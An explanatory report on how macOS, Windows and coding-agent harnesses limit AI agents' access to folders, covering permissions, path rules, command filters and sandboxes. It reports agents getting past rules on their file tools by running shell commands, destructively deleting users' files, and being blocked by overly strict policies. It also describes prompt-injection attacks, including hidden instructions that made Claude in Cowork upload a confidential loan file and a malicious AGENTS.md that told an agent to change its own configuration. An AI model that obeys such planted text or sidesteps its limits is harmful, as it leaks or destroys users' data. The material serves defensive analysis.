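Harm can spread further from a synchronised folder than from a folder on one computer, but the chance of recovery is often better. The developer whose project lost 48,218 files would have been better off with an online copy and its version history. However, synchronisation alone is no substitute for a backup, because it copies mistakes too.

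### Hidden instructions and stolen files

Version history cannot undo a leak. Leaks can start with prompt injection or with an agent's own mistake, such as putting a password into code that it then publishes.

According to Anthropic's safety guidance, prompt injection can succeed only if Claude can both read content from outside the user's trust boundary (the sources the user controls and considers safe) and take an action that could harm the user. If either condition is missing, an attack becomes harder. An agent that reads a malicious invoice but cannot send data out or change files can, at worst, produce a bad summary.

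Anthropic gives personal files as an example of something inside the trust boundary. But an ordinary folder is full of text that other people wrote, such as suppliers' invoices, job applications and downloaded reports. In a synchronised folder, colleagues and outside partners may be able to add more. A single connected folder can therefore contain both an attacker's hidden instruction and the data the attacker wants.

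Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could steal files from a connected folder. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then gives Claude a document found online. The document claims to explain how to analyse such files, but it also contains instructions in text the user cannot see. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file it can find to the attacker's account, without Cowork asking the user to approve anything at any point. That file was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

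Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork by default allowed connections only to a list of approved addresses, to prevent this kind of theft. But the list included Anthropic's own service, where the attacker had an account. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but allegedly not fixed it.

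PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the main demonstration. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records. Both results come from the January 2026 preview, and Anthropic has since replaced the models and much of the design. The results show that theft from a connected folder was possible, but not how often an attack would succeed today. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to recognise malicious instructions and scans untrusted content for them, but that the chance of a successful attack is still not zero.

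The three arrangements in the accountant's example would have made less difference here than against accidental deletion. Read-only access would not have stopped the theft, because uploading a file only requires reading it. Per-file access would have kept the rest of the folder out of reach, but the user wanted Claude to analyse the loan documents, so the stolen file might well have been among the permitted ones. The user or the maker has to close the upload channel to protect the files a task needs.

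Broad read access also helps attackers who don't know what the folder contains. The hidden instructions in the demonstration asked for the largest file, but they could have asked for anything that looked like a password or a contract. An agent has a good chance of finding something valuable among 10,000 readable files, whereas an agent that can read only 40 invoices can't leak anything else.

Anthropic advises users to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate an injection. PromptArmor agrees with Willison that this is unfair to non-programmers. They have a point, since Anthropic also tells users not to expect to check every command. A user watching the demonstration would have seen Claude read documents and run a command, much as it does in an ordinary analysis.

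### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Some files are meant to instruct an agent. Programmers often put a text file called AGENTS.md in a project's folder to explain, for example, how to test the code. Coding agents such as Codex read it when they start work there. An attacker who can put such a file in the folder doesn't need to disguise the instructions.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and an agent working in the folder had followed it. The agent was about to install a known malicious software package when Forever Security's product blocked the installation. The file told the agent to change its own configuration first, after which the attacker could run programs on the computer or take over the user's account.

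Forever Security argues that the Downloads folder is a special case because a web page can save a file there without a click, with a name and contents that the page's owner chooses. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they treat a text file as harmless. The company reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, using the original malicious package for Codex in an isolated virtual machine.

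Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's folder, though the researchers showed that a website could have put it there. The company also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads and that roughly a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. Those figures come from its own customers, who may not be typical, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

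Forever Security asks too little of OpenAI and Anthropic when it says they have nothing to fix because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as intended. A harness could require the user's approval before the agent follows a new instruction file, or it could ignore such files in Downloads, where few people keep projects on purpose.

The attack can also expose more files than a count made at the start would include. If an agent can change its own settings files, a hijacked session can loosen the limits on later ones. The evidence so far concerns coding agents that look for instruction files when they start. Downloads is still a poor folder to connect to an office agent, because websites can add files to it and many people leave bank statements and scanned documents there.

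## What macOS and Windows let users restrict

In a few places on a Mac, including Downloads, Documents and the Desktop, macOS checks whether the app has permission as well as whether the user does. Microsoft has been testing a different approach in Windows, which gives each agent its own user account. Either system can keep an agent out of someone's personal folders, but neither allows the user to let it read them without also letting it change them.

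### Protected folders on a Mac

If the Invoices folder is in Documents, a program has to pass two checks to open march.pdf. The first is ordinary file permissions. The second is a privacy system that developers call TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control), which applies rules to each app. Full Disk Access lets an app past the system's protections for private data, but The Eclectic Light Company points out that it does not let an app open a file that the user's own account may not open.

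Apple's platform security guide lists five kinds of location under "Files and folders": Desktop, Documents, Downloads, network volumes and removable volumes. macOS also protects some data inside the user's Library folder, such as stored mail and messages. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) lists commonly protected folders and reports a failed search for a complete official list. An Invoices folder created directly inside the home folder is outside Apple's five locations, so probably only ordinary file permissions protect it.

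The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) describes two ways an app can get into a protected location, through the user's intent or through the user's consent. Someone who saves a document to the Documents folder through the usual dialog shows intent, and macOS lets the app write there without asking further. A search tool that looks through every file in Documents can't get a separate sign of intent for each one, so it needs consent for the whole location.

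Users usually connect a folder to an agent by choosing it in a dialog, and macOS can treat that choice as intent to give the app access. In April 2026, The Eclectic Light Company described a small test app that works similarly. The user chooses a folder, and the app lists its contents and opens a text file picked at random. This does not trigger the privacy check, because the user's choice of folder covers the files inside. An agent that uses the standard macOS dialog could therefore start work in Documents without a privacy prompt. After that, the app's own checks, such as those in Cowork, determine what the agent may do there.

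Without such a choice, macOS intercepts the request and first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access. The system settings list permissions for individual locations under Files & Folders.

This privacy check also covers shell commands, which many of the harness's own rules miss. macOS generally gives a command the permissions of the app that started it. If an agent's app has no access to Documents, a script it starts, such as totals.py, should have none either. But the same rule can widen access when an agent runs inside Terminal, the Mac's app for typing shell commands, as many coding agents do. If a user gives Terminal Full Disk Access, every command tool that runs there gets it too, including the agent and anything the agent starts. macOS then has no separate permission for the agent. The Eclectic Light Company advises users not to leave Terminal with Full Disk Access for longer than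 necessary.

Taking access back is harder than granting it. One reason, according to Tsai's *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, is that the settings leave out access an app received through a file dialog, so an app may still be able to read Documents when its access to the folder appears switched off. One of Tsai's readers couldn't remove a test app's access by resetting its permissions and restarting the Mac, but succeeded by starting the computer from another volume and deleting a hidden attribute called com.apple.macl. The Eclectic Light Company found in April 2026 that consent for some locations seemed to last indefinitely, because the settings had no control for withdrawing it. Tsai has the opposite problem, with macOS repeatedly showing permission prompts for apps that already had permission.

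In the April tests, macOS asked for consent on removable and network volumes both when the test app opened a file and when it saved one, but agreeing to either also granted the other. A user who let an agent read invoices from a USB stick would also have let it write to the stick. macOS treated an external drive that the tester connected after logging in as a removable volume, but it did not protect a spare volume on a backup drive that had been connected since startup.

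### Full Disk Access and Apple's warning about agents

An agent can summarise invoices in a folder the user has chosen without Full Disk Access, but it may need that permission to search the mail stored on the Mac for missing invoices. In released versions of macOS as of early December 2026, the user can only turn Full Disk Access on or off for each app, and turning it on also gives the app access to the user's messages and browsing history.

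Many apps still request Full Disk Access. Michael Tsai, who develops the spam filter SpamSieve, writes in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026) that all but one of his apps use it, often to get around a missing or faulty feature in macOS. SpamSieve needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history, yet it had no way to request access to the mail alone. Users sometimes add to the problem by granting Full Disk Access because it is often the easiest fix when an app can't open a file.

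In early October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access, a permission it had designed for backup apps. It said that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed people's data without their full understanding. Apple singled out AI agents, writing that as they become more capable and autonomous, "the risks associated with this level of access will grow substantially." Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple also noted a risk to other people. When a user grants access to a communication app's data, it reduces the privacy of everyone who wrote to that user, even though they didn't make that choice.

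Some developers linked the announcement to news that an app called Muse had accessed a journalist's messages. One of them, Jeff Johnson, argued that the journalist had given Muse Full Disk Access and would not admit it. If Johnson is right, macOS worked as designed, but the user didn't know what the permission allowed, which is the problem Apple described.

A post reproduced in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that macOS 27 moved the privacy permissions database to a place where an attacker with Full Disk Access can't change it. Before the move, a hijacked agent with Full Disk Access might have been able to grant itself other permissions. The post also describes a new, apparently undocumented protection for certain apps' data folders. The writer discovered it when Terminal could no longer open the folder where Firefox keeps a user's profile.

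### Choosing folders in macOS 27.3

Apple added the promised controls to the second beta of macOS 27.3 on 16 November 2026. Version 27.3 was still in beta on 6 December, according to *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026). The latest release listed in The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS 27* is 27.2.1, from 9 November. Most Mac users therefore do not have the new controls yet, and Apple may still change them.

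Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes how a user of the second beta grants access:

1. The user opens the Full Disk Access list in System Settings, clicks the plus button and finds the app on the disk. In earlier versions, an app that had tried to open a protected folder was usually in the list already, with a switch beside it.
2. A dialog appears, with "Choose Folders" as the default button. The user can pick the protected folders that the app may open and stop there.
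3. To grant everything, the user clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead, then a red "OK" button for each type of data the app could reach.
4. Only after the last "OK" does the "Turn On Full Disk Access" button become active.
5. The user enters a password and clicks "Modify Settings".

Access is now narrower by default, and a user can no longer grant broad access with a single switch. A user who wants an agent to search old mail can give it access to the Mail folder but not to messages.

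Users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). An app with Full Disk Access gets a permanent warning sign in the settings, and macOS lists such apps in the menu bar (Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*). These reminders matter because Apple left existing permissions in force. An agent given Full Disk Access last summer keeps it after the update, and its user never has to go through the new dialog.

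Developers of backup apps can apply for an entitlement, a permission built into the app, to keep the old procedure for new installations. Tsai could not tell whether the entitlement only removes some warning screens or also permits things that other apps can no longer do.

A folder limit is of little use if the agent can operate another app that has the files open. In macOS 27.2, one switch called "Device Control and Data Access" lets an app control any other app, record the screen and monitor the keyboard. Version 27.3 splits it in two. One part is for assistive technologies, such as tools for people who can't use a mouse. The other, "System & App Protection Override", is for automation and lets the user name the apps a tool may control. In *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, Hackett (2026) quotes the example of a tool that may use Mail but not Messages. A user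 could presumably let an agent control a spreadsheet program but not the file manager, although the agent could still open other documents from within the spreadsheet program.

Tsai objects mainly to what the second beta's new dialog leaves out, such as a read-only choice. As a user, he would share data more readily if he knew that an app couldn't damage it. He worries less about apps reading his data because he blocks most of them from the network, so they can't send it out. As a developer, he doesn't want to frighten people away by asking for more access than his app needs. Developers of agents have the same problem. An agent that searches a user's old mail for invoices needs to read the Mail folder, but the only permission available also lets it delete the mail.

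Tsai also found that apps had no programming interface for the new permissions, so an app could neither tell macOS which folders it needed nor find out which ones the user had chosen. If an agent needed the Mail folder, its maker had to write instructions for the user to follow to find the right settings page. Apple advises users to contact the app's developer if they are unsure which folders to choose. An agent's developer would have trouble answering, because the right folders depend on what the user will ask the agent to do.

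The third beta, which a user on X described on 3 December, appears to address part of this. It introduces "Private Folders", and Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that apps can now request access to specific sensitive folders. According to Neto, when an app requests the Mail or Messages folder, macOS shows how many emails or messages the folder contains and the date of the oldest. The prompt also includes a notice that the app will have access to future messages. Network volumes and removable drives have separate prompts.

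The prompt shows the number of emails that would be exposed, a rough measure of the blast radius, while the user can still refuse. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) presents this count as part of Apple's effort to limit what AI automation tools can access. But the permission is as broad as before, and an app that receives it can read, delete, change and export everything in the folder. In October, Tsai had found no record of what an app did with its access, and the reports on the third beta don't mention one.

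Viticci notes that Siri AI, Apple's own assistant, has abilities comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't go through the same dialogs or appear in the Full Disk Access list. He has some sympathy with the complaint that Apple benefits from discouraging access for competitors' agents. He still prefers the new system, and expects that people who distrust Meta or OpenAI may be more willing to try their agents if macOS limits those agents to certain folders. That would only work if the companies made their apps work with partial access.

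### A separate account for Windows agents

When a Mac user chooses folders in the new dialog, the agent still runs under the user's own account, whereas Microsoft's experiment runs it under a different one. Microsoft's page on the experiment (Microsoft, 2025) was last updated on 5 December 2025 and describes a preview for people who test early versions of Windows. Newer builds may differ from the details below.

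The feature, called agent workspace, runs an agent in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the agent can click and type in apps while the user does something else. Microsoft says this is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine. The agent signs in under an account created for it, and one agent's access does not automatically extend to another. The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, Microsoft's experimental assistant for tasks such as organising files.

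A separate account for the agent lets Windows distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which Microsoft lists among its security goals. On a Mac, a file that an agent deletes through Terminal looks much like one that the user deleted there. Because Windows checks programs by their account, a script that the agent starts should also face the same limits as the agent, however the script carries out its file operations. The agent's permissions appear in a folder's ordinary access control settings.

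By default, the agent account has only limited access to the user's personal files. When the agent needs some, Windows can open six folders to it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the experimental setting made all six available, and the only way to limit access to them was to turn the setting off again. A later build, 26100.7344, added a choice for each agent:

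- "Allow Always" lets the agent use the folders whenever it needs to.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows prompt the user when the agent needs access.
- "Never allow" refuses every request.

The choice applies to all six folders together. In *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*, published in September, Mills (2026) still reports that users cannot allow Documents while blocking Pictures. Someone who wants an agent to summarize the invoices in Documents must give it read and write access to the family photographs in Pictures as well. The Windows preview offers less precise control over folders than Cowork, where the user can at least connect the Invoices folder alone.

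The preview falls short of the principles Microsoft sets out on the same page, which are that agents should follow least privilege and that their privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound." Permission for six folders at once is not granular, and "Allow Always" has no time limit. Microsoft promises more detailed controls before general release. Windows can already enforce them, because its access control lists can let an account read a folder but not change it. The preview has no setting that offers users this option.

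The agent account can also use any folder that is open to everyone who signs in to the computer, such as the public user profiles. It can use every app installed for all users, unless someone reinstalls an app for particular accounts. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer.

The feature also protects only against agents that run in the workspace. An agent that the user starts like any other Windows program runs under the user's own account, where the prompt for the six folders does not apply. The user then depends on the agent's harness and any sandbox its maker has added.

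### Read-only access in other software

Operating systems and browsers already enforce the distinction that Tsai wants. Apple's App Sandbox limits a Mac app to the resources its developer has declared. Apple's developer documentation lists two entitlements for files and folders that the user selects in a dialog. The first, com.apple.security.files.user-selected.read-only, lets the app open what the user selects but not change it. The second, which ends in "read-write", allows both. With the first, a PDF viewer can display march.pdf, but macOS will stop it from saving over the file, even if a bug makes it try. Developers can't declare Full Disk Access in this way because the user grants it in the system settings, as AppleInsider's *How to toggle removable and full disk access for apps in macOS* explains.

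The developer chooses the entitlement, which applies to everything the app does with the files a user selects. This works for a viewer, which never needs to write to them. An agent's developer can't predict what users will ask for and will therefore declare read-write access. A user who only wants a summary can't temporarily switch the app to read-only access.

Browsers come closer to letting users choose access for each task. The File System Access API, a programming interface, lets a website work with a file or folder that the visitor picks on their computer. Its specification defines two modes, "read" and "readwrite". A site that asks for a folder gets read access unless it requests "readwrite", and it can ask for write access later, when it has something to save. An agent running as a web page could therefore read the eleven PDF invoices and request write access only if the user wanted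 corrections. If the user refused, the site would keep its read access. The write permission still covers the whole folder and does not distinguish adding a summary from overwriting an invoice.

The table compares these systems. The macOS entries describe version 27.2.1 and the 27.3 betas as of 6 December 2026, and the Windows entry describes the December 2025 preview.

| System | Smallest unit the user can grant | Read-only option | Separate identity for each agent | Taking access back |
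|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS, Files & Folders | One protected location, such as Documents | No | One per app; command tools share the identity of the app that starts them | In the settings, which leave out access given through file dialogs |
| macOS 27.2.1, Full Disk Access | All protected data | No | As above | Switch in the settings |
| macOS 27.3 betas | One protected folder, such as Mail | No | As above | In the settings |
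| Windows agent workspace | Six personal folders together | No | Yes, a separate account | "Never allow" for one agent, or turning the feature off |
| macOS App Sandbox | One file or folder | Yes, but the developer chooses it | One per app | No list of selected files in the settings |
| File System Access API | One file or folder | Yes, the site requests a mode and the user can refuse | One per website | In the browser's site permissions |

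## Path rules, command filters and sandboxes inside agent tools

Some agent tools, mostly those for coding, let a user limit what the agent does inside a folder, sometimes more precisely than macOS or Windows can. Programmers have long needed this because they often keep a file of passwords and keys next to the code that uses them.

Suppose the Invoices folder also contains credentials.txt, which holds the company's bank login. The user wants a coding agent to read the invoices but never that file. Three controls could enforce this, and each covers cases the others miss. A path rule applies when the agent calls a built-in file tool, a command filter when it submits a shell command, and a sandbox while the command runs.

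### Path rules on built-in tools

The harness applies a path rule by checking which tool the model has called and which file the call names. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. In Claude Code, for example, a user can write a rule that denies the Read tool access to credentials.txt. As of 25 November 2026, according to Anthropic, that rule also stops the Edit and Write tools from changing the file. Anthropic says Claude Code applies the rule to its search tools too, but only on a best-effort basis.

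When several rules match, Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. A user who denies access to the whole Invoices folder therefore can't use an allow rule to make an exception for one file in it, such as march.pdf. An organisation's administrator can set a deny rule that users cannot override, as the University of Vermont tells its staff.

Claude Code also checks where links lead. An allow rule applies only if it matches both the path in the call and the file that path leads to, while a deny rule applies if it matches either one. If a deny rule covered credentials.txt, the Read tool would refuse to open a link called notes.txt that led to it.

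A rule can also fail because the user wrote it incorrectly. In Claude Code, a path that begins with one slash looks like a full location, but the harness interprets it relative to a folder that depends on where the user saved the rule. A rule for /Users/ana/Invoices/credentials.txt would therefore miss the file, and the correct form begins with two slashes. Some users might list the file in a .claudeignore file, which has no effect. New rules are worth testing on a file with harmless contents. Even a correct rule does not cover a script that opens the file directly.

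### Filters on the text of shell commands

A command filter compares the text of a shell command with a set of patterns, then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. Developers use filters to stop dangerous commands and to let harmless ones run without a prompt. Claude Code, for example, has a fixed list of commands it treats as read-only and normally runs without asking. It splits a chain into separate commands, each of which needs permission, and one forbidden command blocks the whole chain.

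Claude Code applies the credentials rule to common commands such as "cat" only when the command names the file. A command that searches the whole folder may print lines from credentials.txt without naming the file, and the rule does not cover that.

Filters have this limit because a command's text doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues point out that different commands can have the same effect, and that one command can have different effects depending on its arguments and surroundings. For example, a build command runs whatever instructions the project's files contain, so the same command could compile the code or copy the user's keys. Anthropic says that a rule denying a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program."

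Filters help against ordinary mistakes, since a model that makes one has usually written the command in its standard form. They are weaker when the model is trying to get past an obstacle, which can happen without any attack. According to one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, five of the six models tested in Cursor tried shell commands to read files that the user had told Cursor to ignore.

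### Sandboxes around running commands

In a sandbox, the operating system checks each file that a program tries to open, so it can stop totals.py from reading credentials.txt. According to Anthropic, as of 21 October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows, but not directly on Windows. When it is on, commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so commands can still read credentials.txt, along with almost everything else on the computer, unless the user changes the settings.

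The user could add the file to the sandbox's list of forbidden reads. This would stop the script but not the Read tool. A path rule works better because Claude Code adds path rules to the sandbox's limits when the sandbox is on. The table shows what each arrangement blocks:

| How the agent tries to read credentials.txt | Path rule, sandbox off | Sandbox setting only | Path rule, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
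| Read tool | Blocked | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Common shell command that names the file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Script, or search of the whole folder | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Local MCP server | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

The last column assumes that the command stays in the sandbox. By default, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside. In Manual mode, the user then gets a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", unless an earlier rule already allows the command. To avoid interruptions, a user may have allowed Python scripts, and that rule may also let totals.py run outside the sandbox and read credentials.txt. Claude Code has settings that turn off both behaviours.

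Claude Code offers masking for secrets that a program needs to use but the agent should not read. On Linux and WSL2, a sandboxed command that opens a masked file gets a placeholder instead of the secret. When the command contacts an approved website, a separate program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real secret, so the command can log in without ever having it. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files completely. Masking affects only sandboxed commands, so the user still needs a path rule for the Read tool.

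Some of these rules also affect office work. According to Anthropic's permissions page, a rule that blocks all use of Claude Code's shell tool also stops Claude from running shell commands in Cowork. An employer could use this rule to restrict Cowork to its other tools, but Cowork then couldn't run scripts such as totals.py.

### Six coding agents in spring 2026

Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards in six coding agents. They give no version numbers for this comparison, but retrieved the makers' documentation between 27 March and 1 April 2026. The second and third columns describe what the built-in tools do by default:

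| Agent | Writing inside the project | Files outside the project | User's own path rules | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | By path and tool | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | None | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | By path and tool | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | By tool only | 75 | Optional |
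| Cursor | Allows | Allows | Best-effort blocklist | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | None | 122 | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again without one.

None of the six agent tools combined per-path rules with a sandbox that was on by default. OpenCode users could block the Read tool from opening credentials.txt, but no sandbox stopped a script from opening it. The number of command rules is also a poor measure of safety. VS Code Copilot had 122 rules in 5,600 lines of code, but it still evaluated commands by their text.

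Strict defaults caused some agents to fail tasks or take extra steps. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 112 small file tasks. Gemini CLI 0.29.0 completed 92% of those inside the project but only 55% of those outside it, mostly because its own policy blocked access. Codex 0.101.0 completed every task but averaged 1.8 tool calls, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code 2.1.45. Codex often tried a command in its sandbox, failed, asked the user and ran it again.

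Google also makes a coding agent for Android Studio, its program for writing Android apps. Google's undated page *Manage agent permissions* describes separate permissions for project files, folders outside the project and sensitive data such as credentials. If the user has already granted read access, the agent runs common commands such as file searches without asking for approval. These are Android Studio settings, and Gemini CLI may not offer the same ones.

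### Codex's read, write and deny levels

The entry for Codex's path rules soon went out of date. By 2 July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* described a beta feature with three access levels for a file or folder: "read", "write" and "deny". A user could make the Invoices folder writable while denying all access to credentials.txt. In a similar example from OpenAI, commands can write to a project but cannot read its .env files, where programmers often store keys.

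These levels are part of the sandbox, so they also apply to scripts. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as of June 2026, the sandbox covers both Codex's built-in file operations and the commands it starts. When rules conflict, Codex gives priority to the more specific path, unlike Claude Code's path rules, so a user can deny the whole Documents folder and then reopen one subfolder.

Codex can also work in read-only mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, says that Codex recommends this mode for folders without version control, such as Git, and recommends letting the agent write in folders that have it. An ordinary Invoices folder would therefore start as read-only, and Codex would ask before saving a summary. This is a sensible default for files that are hard to restore.

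Users have some reason to test these limits before relying on them. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer despite documentation describing settings to prevent it. OpenAI's July page is newer, so the warning may no longer apply. OpenAI provides a command that runs a program under a chosen set of limits, so a user can check whether the program can open a harmless test file.

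When a rule blocks files by pattern, such as every file ending in .env, Codex on Linux and Windows may search for matching files before the sandbox starts, down to a depth that the user sets. A matching file in a deeper subfolder would presumably stay readable. A rule that gives the exact path of credentials.txt avoids this problem.

### Safeguard failures in 147 reports

In their collection of 290 public reports, Zhong and colleagues found that safeguards failed in 147, about half. They counted three kinds of failure, which add up to more than 147 because one report can contain several:

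- In 77 reports, shell commands escaped the rules on built-in tools. In one, OpenCode's rules blocked the agent from reading a .env file, so the agent printed the file with a shell command and then overwrote it.
- In 52 reports, a command filter missed a command's effect. Some attackers used commands on an approved list to write files or run programs of their own.
- In 41 reports, the sandbox fitted the work badly. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks such as running tests, while others left valuable files exposed.

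Some of the 147 reports describe weaknesses that nobody had exploited, rather than actual harm. A stricter sandbox would solve some of the problems in the 41 sandbox reports but make others worse. The 77 failures in the largest group show most clearly that a path rule needs support from a control that also covers the shell. Claude Code's November rules would stop only the simplest of these failures, in which a common command names the forbidden file.

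One response is to make the agent do all its work through a single route that the harness can check. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes the usual choice as one between a fixed set of tools, which is easy to control but limits what the agent can do, and a sandboxed shell, which is flexible but supports only broad limits. In the paper's system, the agent writes programs in Haskell, a language that can restrict a program's effects before it runs.

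To open a file, an agent's program needs a token for the folder that contains it. The program can narrow the token to one file but cannot create a token for another folder. If the program's code tries to open a file using a plain-text path, the system rejects the program before it starts. The system also follows symbolic links and refuses any that lead outside the folder. Zhou and colleagues present this as an addition to operating system sandboxes. The approach would be hard to use for much office work, because an agent often needs existing programs written in other languages. The paper's example also uses one token to read a file and write another in the same folder.

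### Files inside a writable folder

An agent summarising invoices doesn't need credentials.txt, so a sandbox can protect that file by denying access to it. But if the agent has permission to write to march.pdf, the sandbox can't protect the invoice from damage, because the operating system can check which file a program is changing but not whether the user wants the change. Correcting an invoice and erasing its contents are both writes, and OpenAI's "write" level also includes creating, renaming and deleting files.

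In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Cowork copied files from iCloud, Apple's online storage service, but the copies were only empty placeholders. It then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. Cowork ran shell commands in a virtual machine at the time, but this did not protect the documents because they were among the files it could change.

Turning on a sandbox can remove a check on changes to the files inside it. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if the user has chosen Manual mode. Claude Code would still prompt the user before using its Edit tool on totals.csv, but a shell command could overwrite the same file without a prompt. Anthropic offers another sandbox mode that keeps the usual prompts.

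Both tools protect a few files inside writable folders. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, so a hijacked command can't loosen them. Codex makes its settings folder and the folder where Git stores a project's history read-only. A faulty command in Codex's sandbox might therefore delete the current files but leave their earlier versions intact. Claude Code protects only certain parts of the Git folder, so the history is more exposed. These protections don't cover ordinary files such as invoices.

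A sandboxed command can also cause harm indirectly. OpenAI warns that it may change a script or another file that a person or program later runs outside the sandbox. In a shared folder, that person could be a colleague who has never used the agent.

To protect existing invoices, the user has to withhold permission to write to them. With Codex's levels, the user could make Invoices read-only, deny access to credentials.txt and allow writing only in a subfolder for summaries, which would be enough for the original request. If the user instead wanted the agent to correct totals.csv, the agent would need write access to that file, which would also let it replace every figure with a wrong one.

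## Why a level between no access and full access is often missing

Codex and some managed versions of Cowork have a read-only level, but Anthropic does not document one for ordinary Cowork plans. The company does not explain why in its help pages or its engineering account of Cowork.

The four difficulties below may plausibly explain why makers often leave out this level. Researchers or makers have documented each difficulty, but its role in makers' decisions is inferred.

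| Explanation | Documented | Inferred about makers |
|---|---|---|
| A task's file needs are hard to predict | Researchers treat prediction as an unsolved problem | They feared that tasks would fail under narrower access |
| Shell commands get around narrow rules | Makers and researchers describe the gaps | They did not want to offer a level they couldn't enforce everywhere |
| More choices burden users and developers | Anthropic and independent developers complain of the burden | They kept the connection simple to attract users |
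| Approval prompts do the job instead | Makers rely heavily on prompts | They considered prompts an adequate substitute |

### Predicting what a task needs

A request often doesn't show which files the task involves. Suppose a user asks for a summary of last month's invoices, and one of them, march.pdf, refers to a credit note in another subfolder. A list of permitted files drawn up beforehand would probably omit the credit note, and the summary would be wrong. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that hand-written access rules "quickly become inadequate" because an agent's plans change as it learns new facts.

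Software could predict the permissions instead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems, five of which predict the rules from context, such as the user's request. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents a preliminary prediction model based on a survey of 205 users. Prediction is riskier for a follow-up request because the agent has already read the invoices, and an instruction hidden in one could influence the new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the agent's context first would be secure but make the agent less useful.

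Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies, which are fixed limits that the harness applies whatever the task, contributed to 130 of their 290 public reports of file misuse. Some limits were too loose, and agents with permission to write anywhere in a project overwrote credential files or discarded work not yet saved in Git. Others were so strict that users turned them off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection to let the agent clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

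Zhong and colleagues conclude that fixed rules set in advance don't suit agents. The count is weaker evidence against simple levels, because it includes cases where too much access caused the damage, and a lower level could have prevented some of them.

A read-only level needs no forecast of individual files. The user only has to know whether the task involves changing anything, which the request usually makes clear. Several of the tasks that Anthropic suggests for Cowork would work without permission to change existing files:

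| Suggested task | What it does to existing files | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Make an expense report from receipts | Reads them | One report |
| Find themes and action items in meeting notes | Reads them | A summary |
| Find outliers in data | Reads them | Perhaps a chart |
| Rename files to a consistent pattern | Renames them | Nothing |
| Sort the Downloads folder by type and date | Moves them | New subfolders |

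The expense report, the meeting notes and the data analysis need only read access and somewhere to save the result. Renaming and sorting files require more access, but neither involves changing a file's contents.

If the user chooses read-only access and the agent later needs more, the harness can ask for it then, as browsers already do for websites. The failed attempt wastes a little time, but too much access can result in the user losing files. Zhang and colleagues combine rules that adapt to each task with a fixed layer that limits the damage when the adaptive rules are wrong. A read-only folder could limit damage in the same way.

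A create-only level, which would let the agent add files but not change or delete existing ones, also doesn't require a forecast. It is harder to provide because basic Unix permissions don't separate adding files from deleting them. Some programs also save a document by writing a temporary file and renaming it, which a strict create-only level would block. Read-only access with a separate output folder avoids most of these problems.

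The prediction argument is much stronger when the aim is privacy, because someone or something would have to pick out the relevant invoices before the agent could read them.

### Enforcing a level on shell commands

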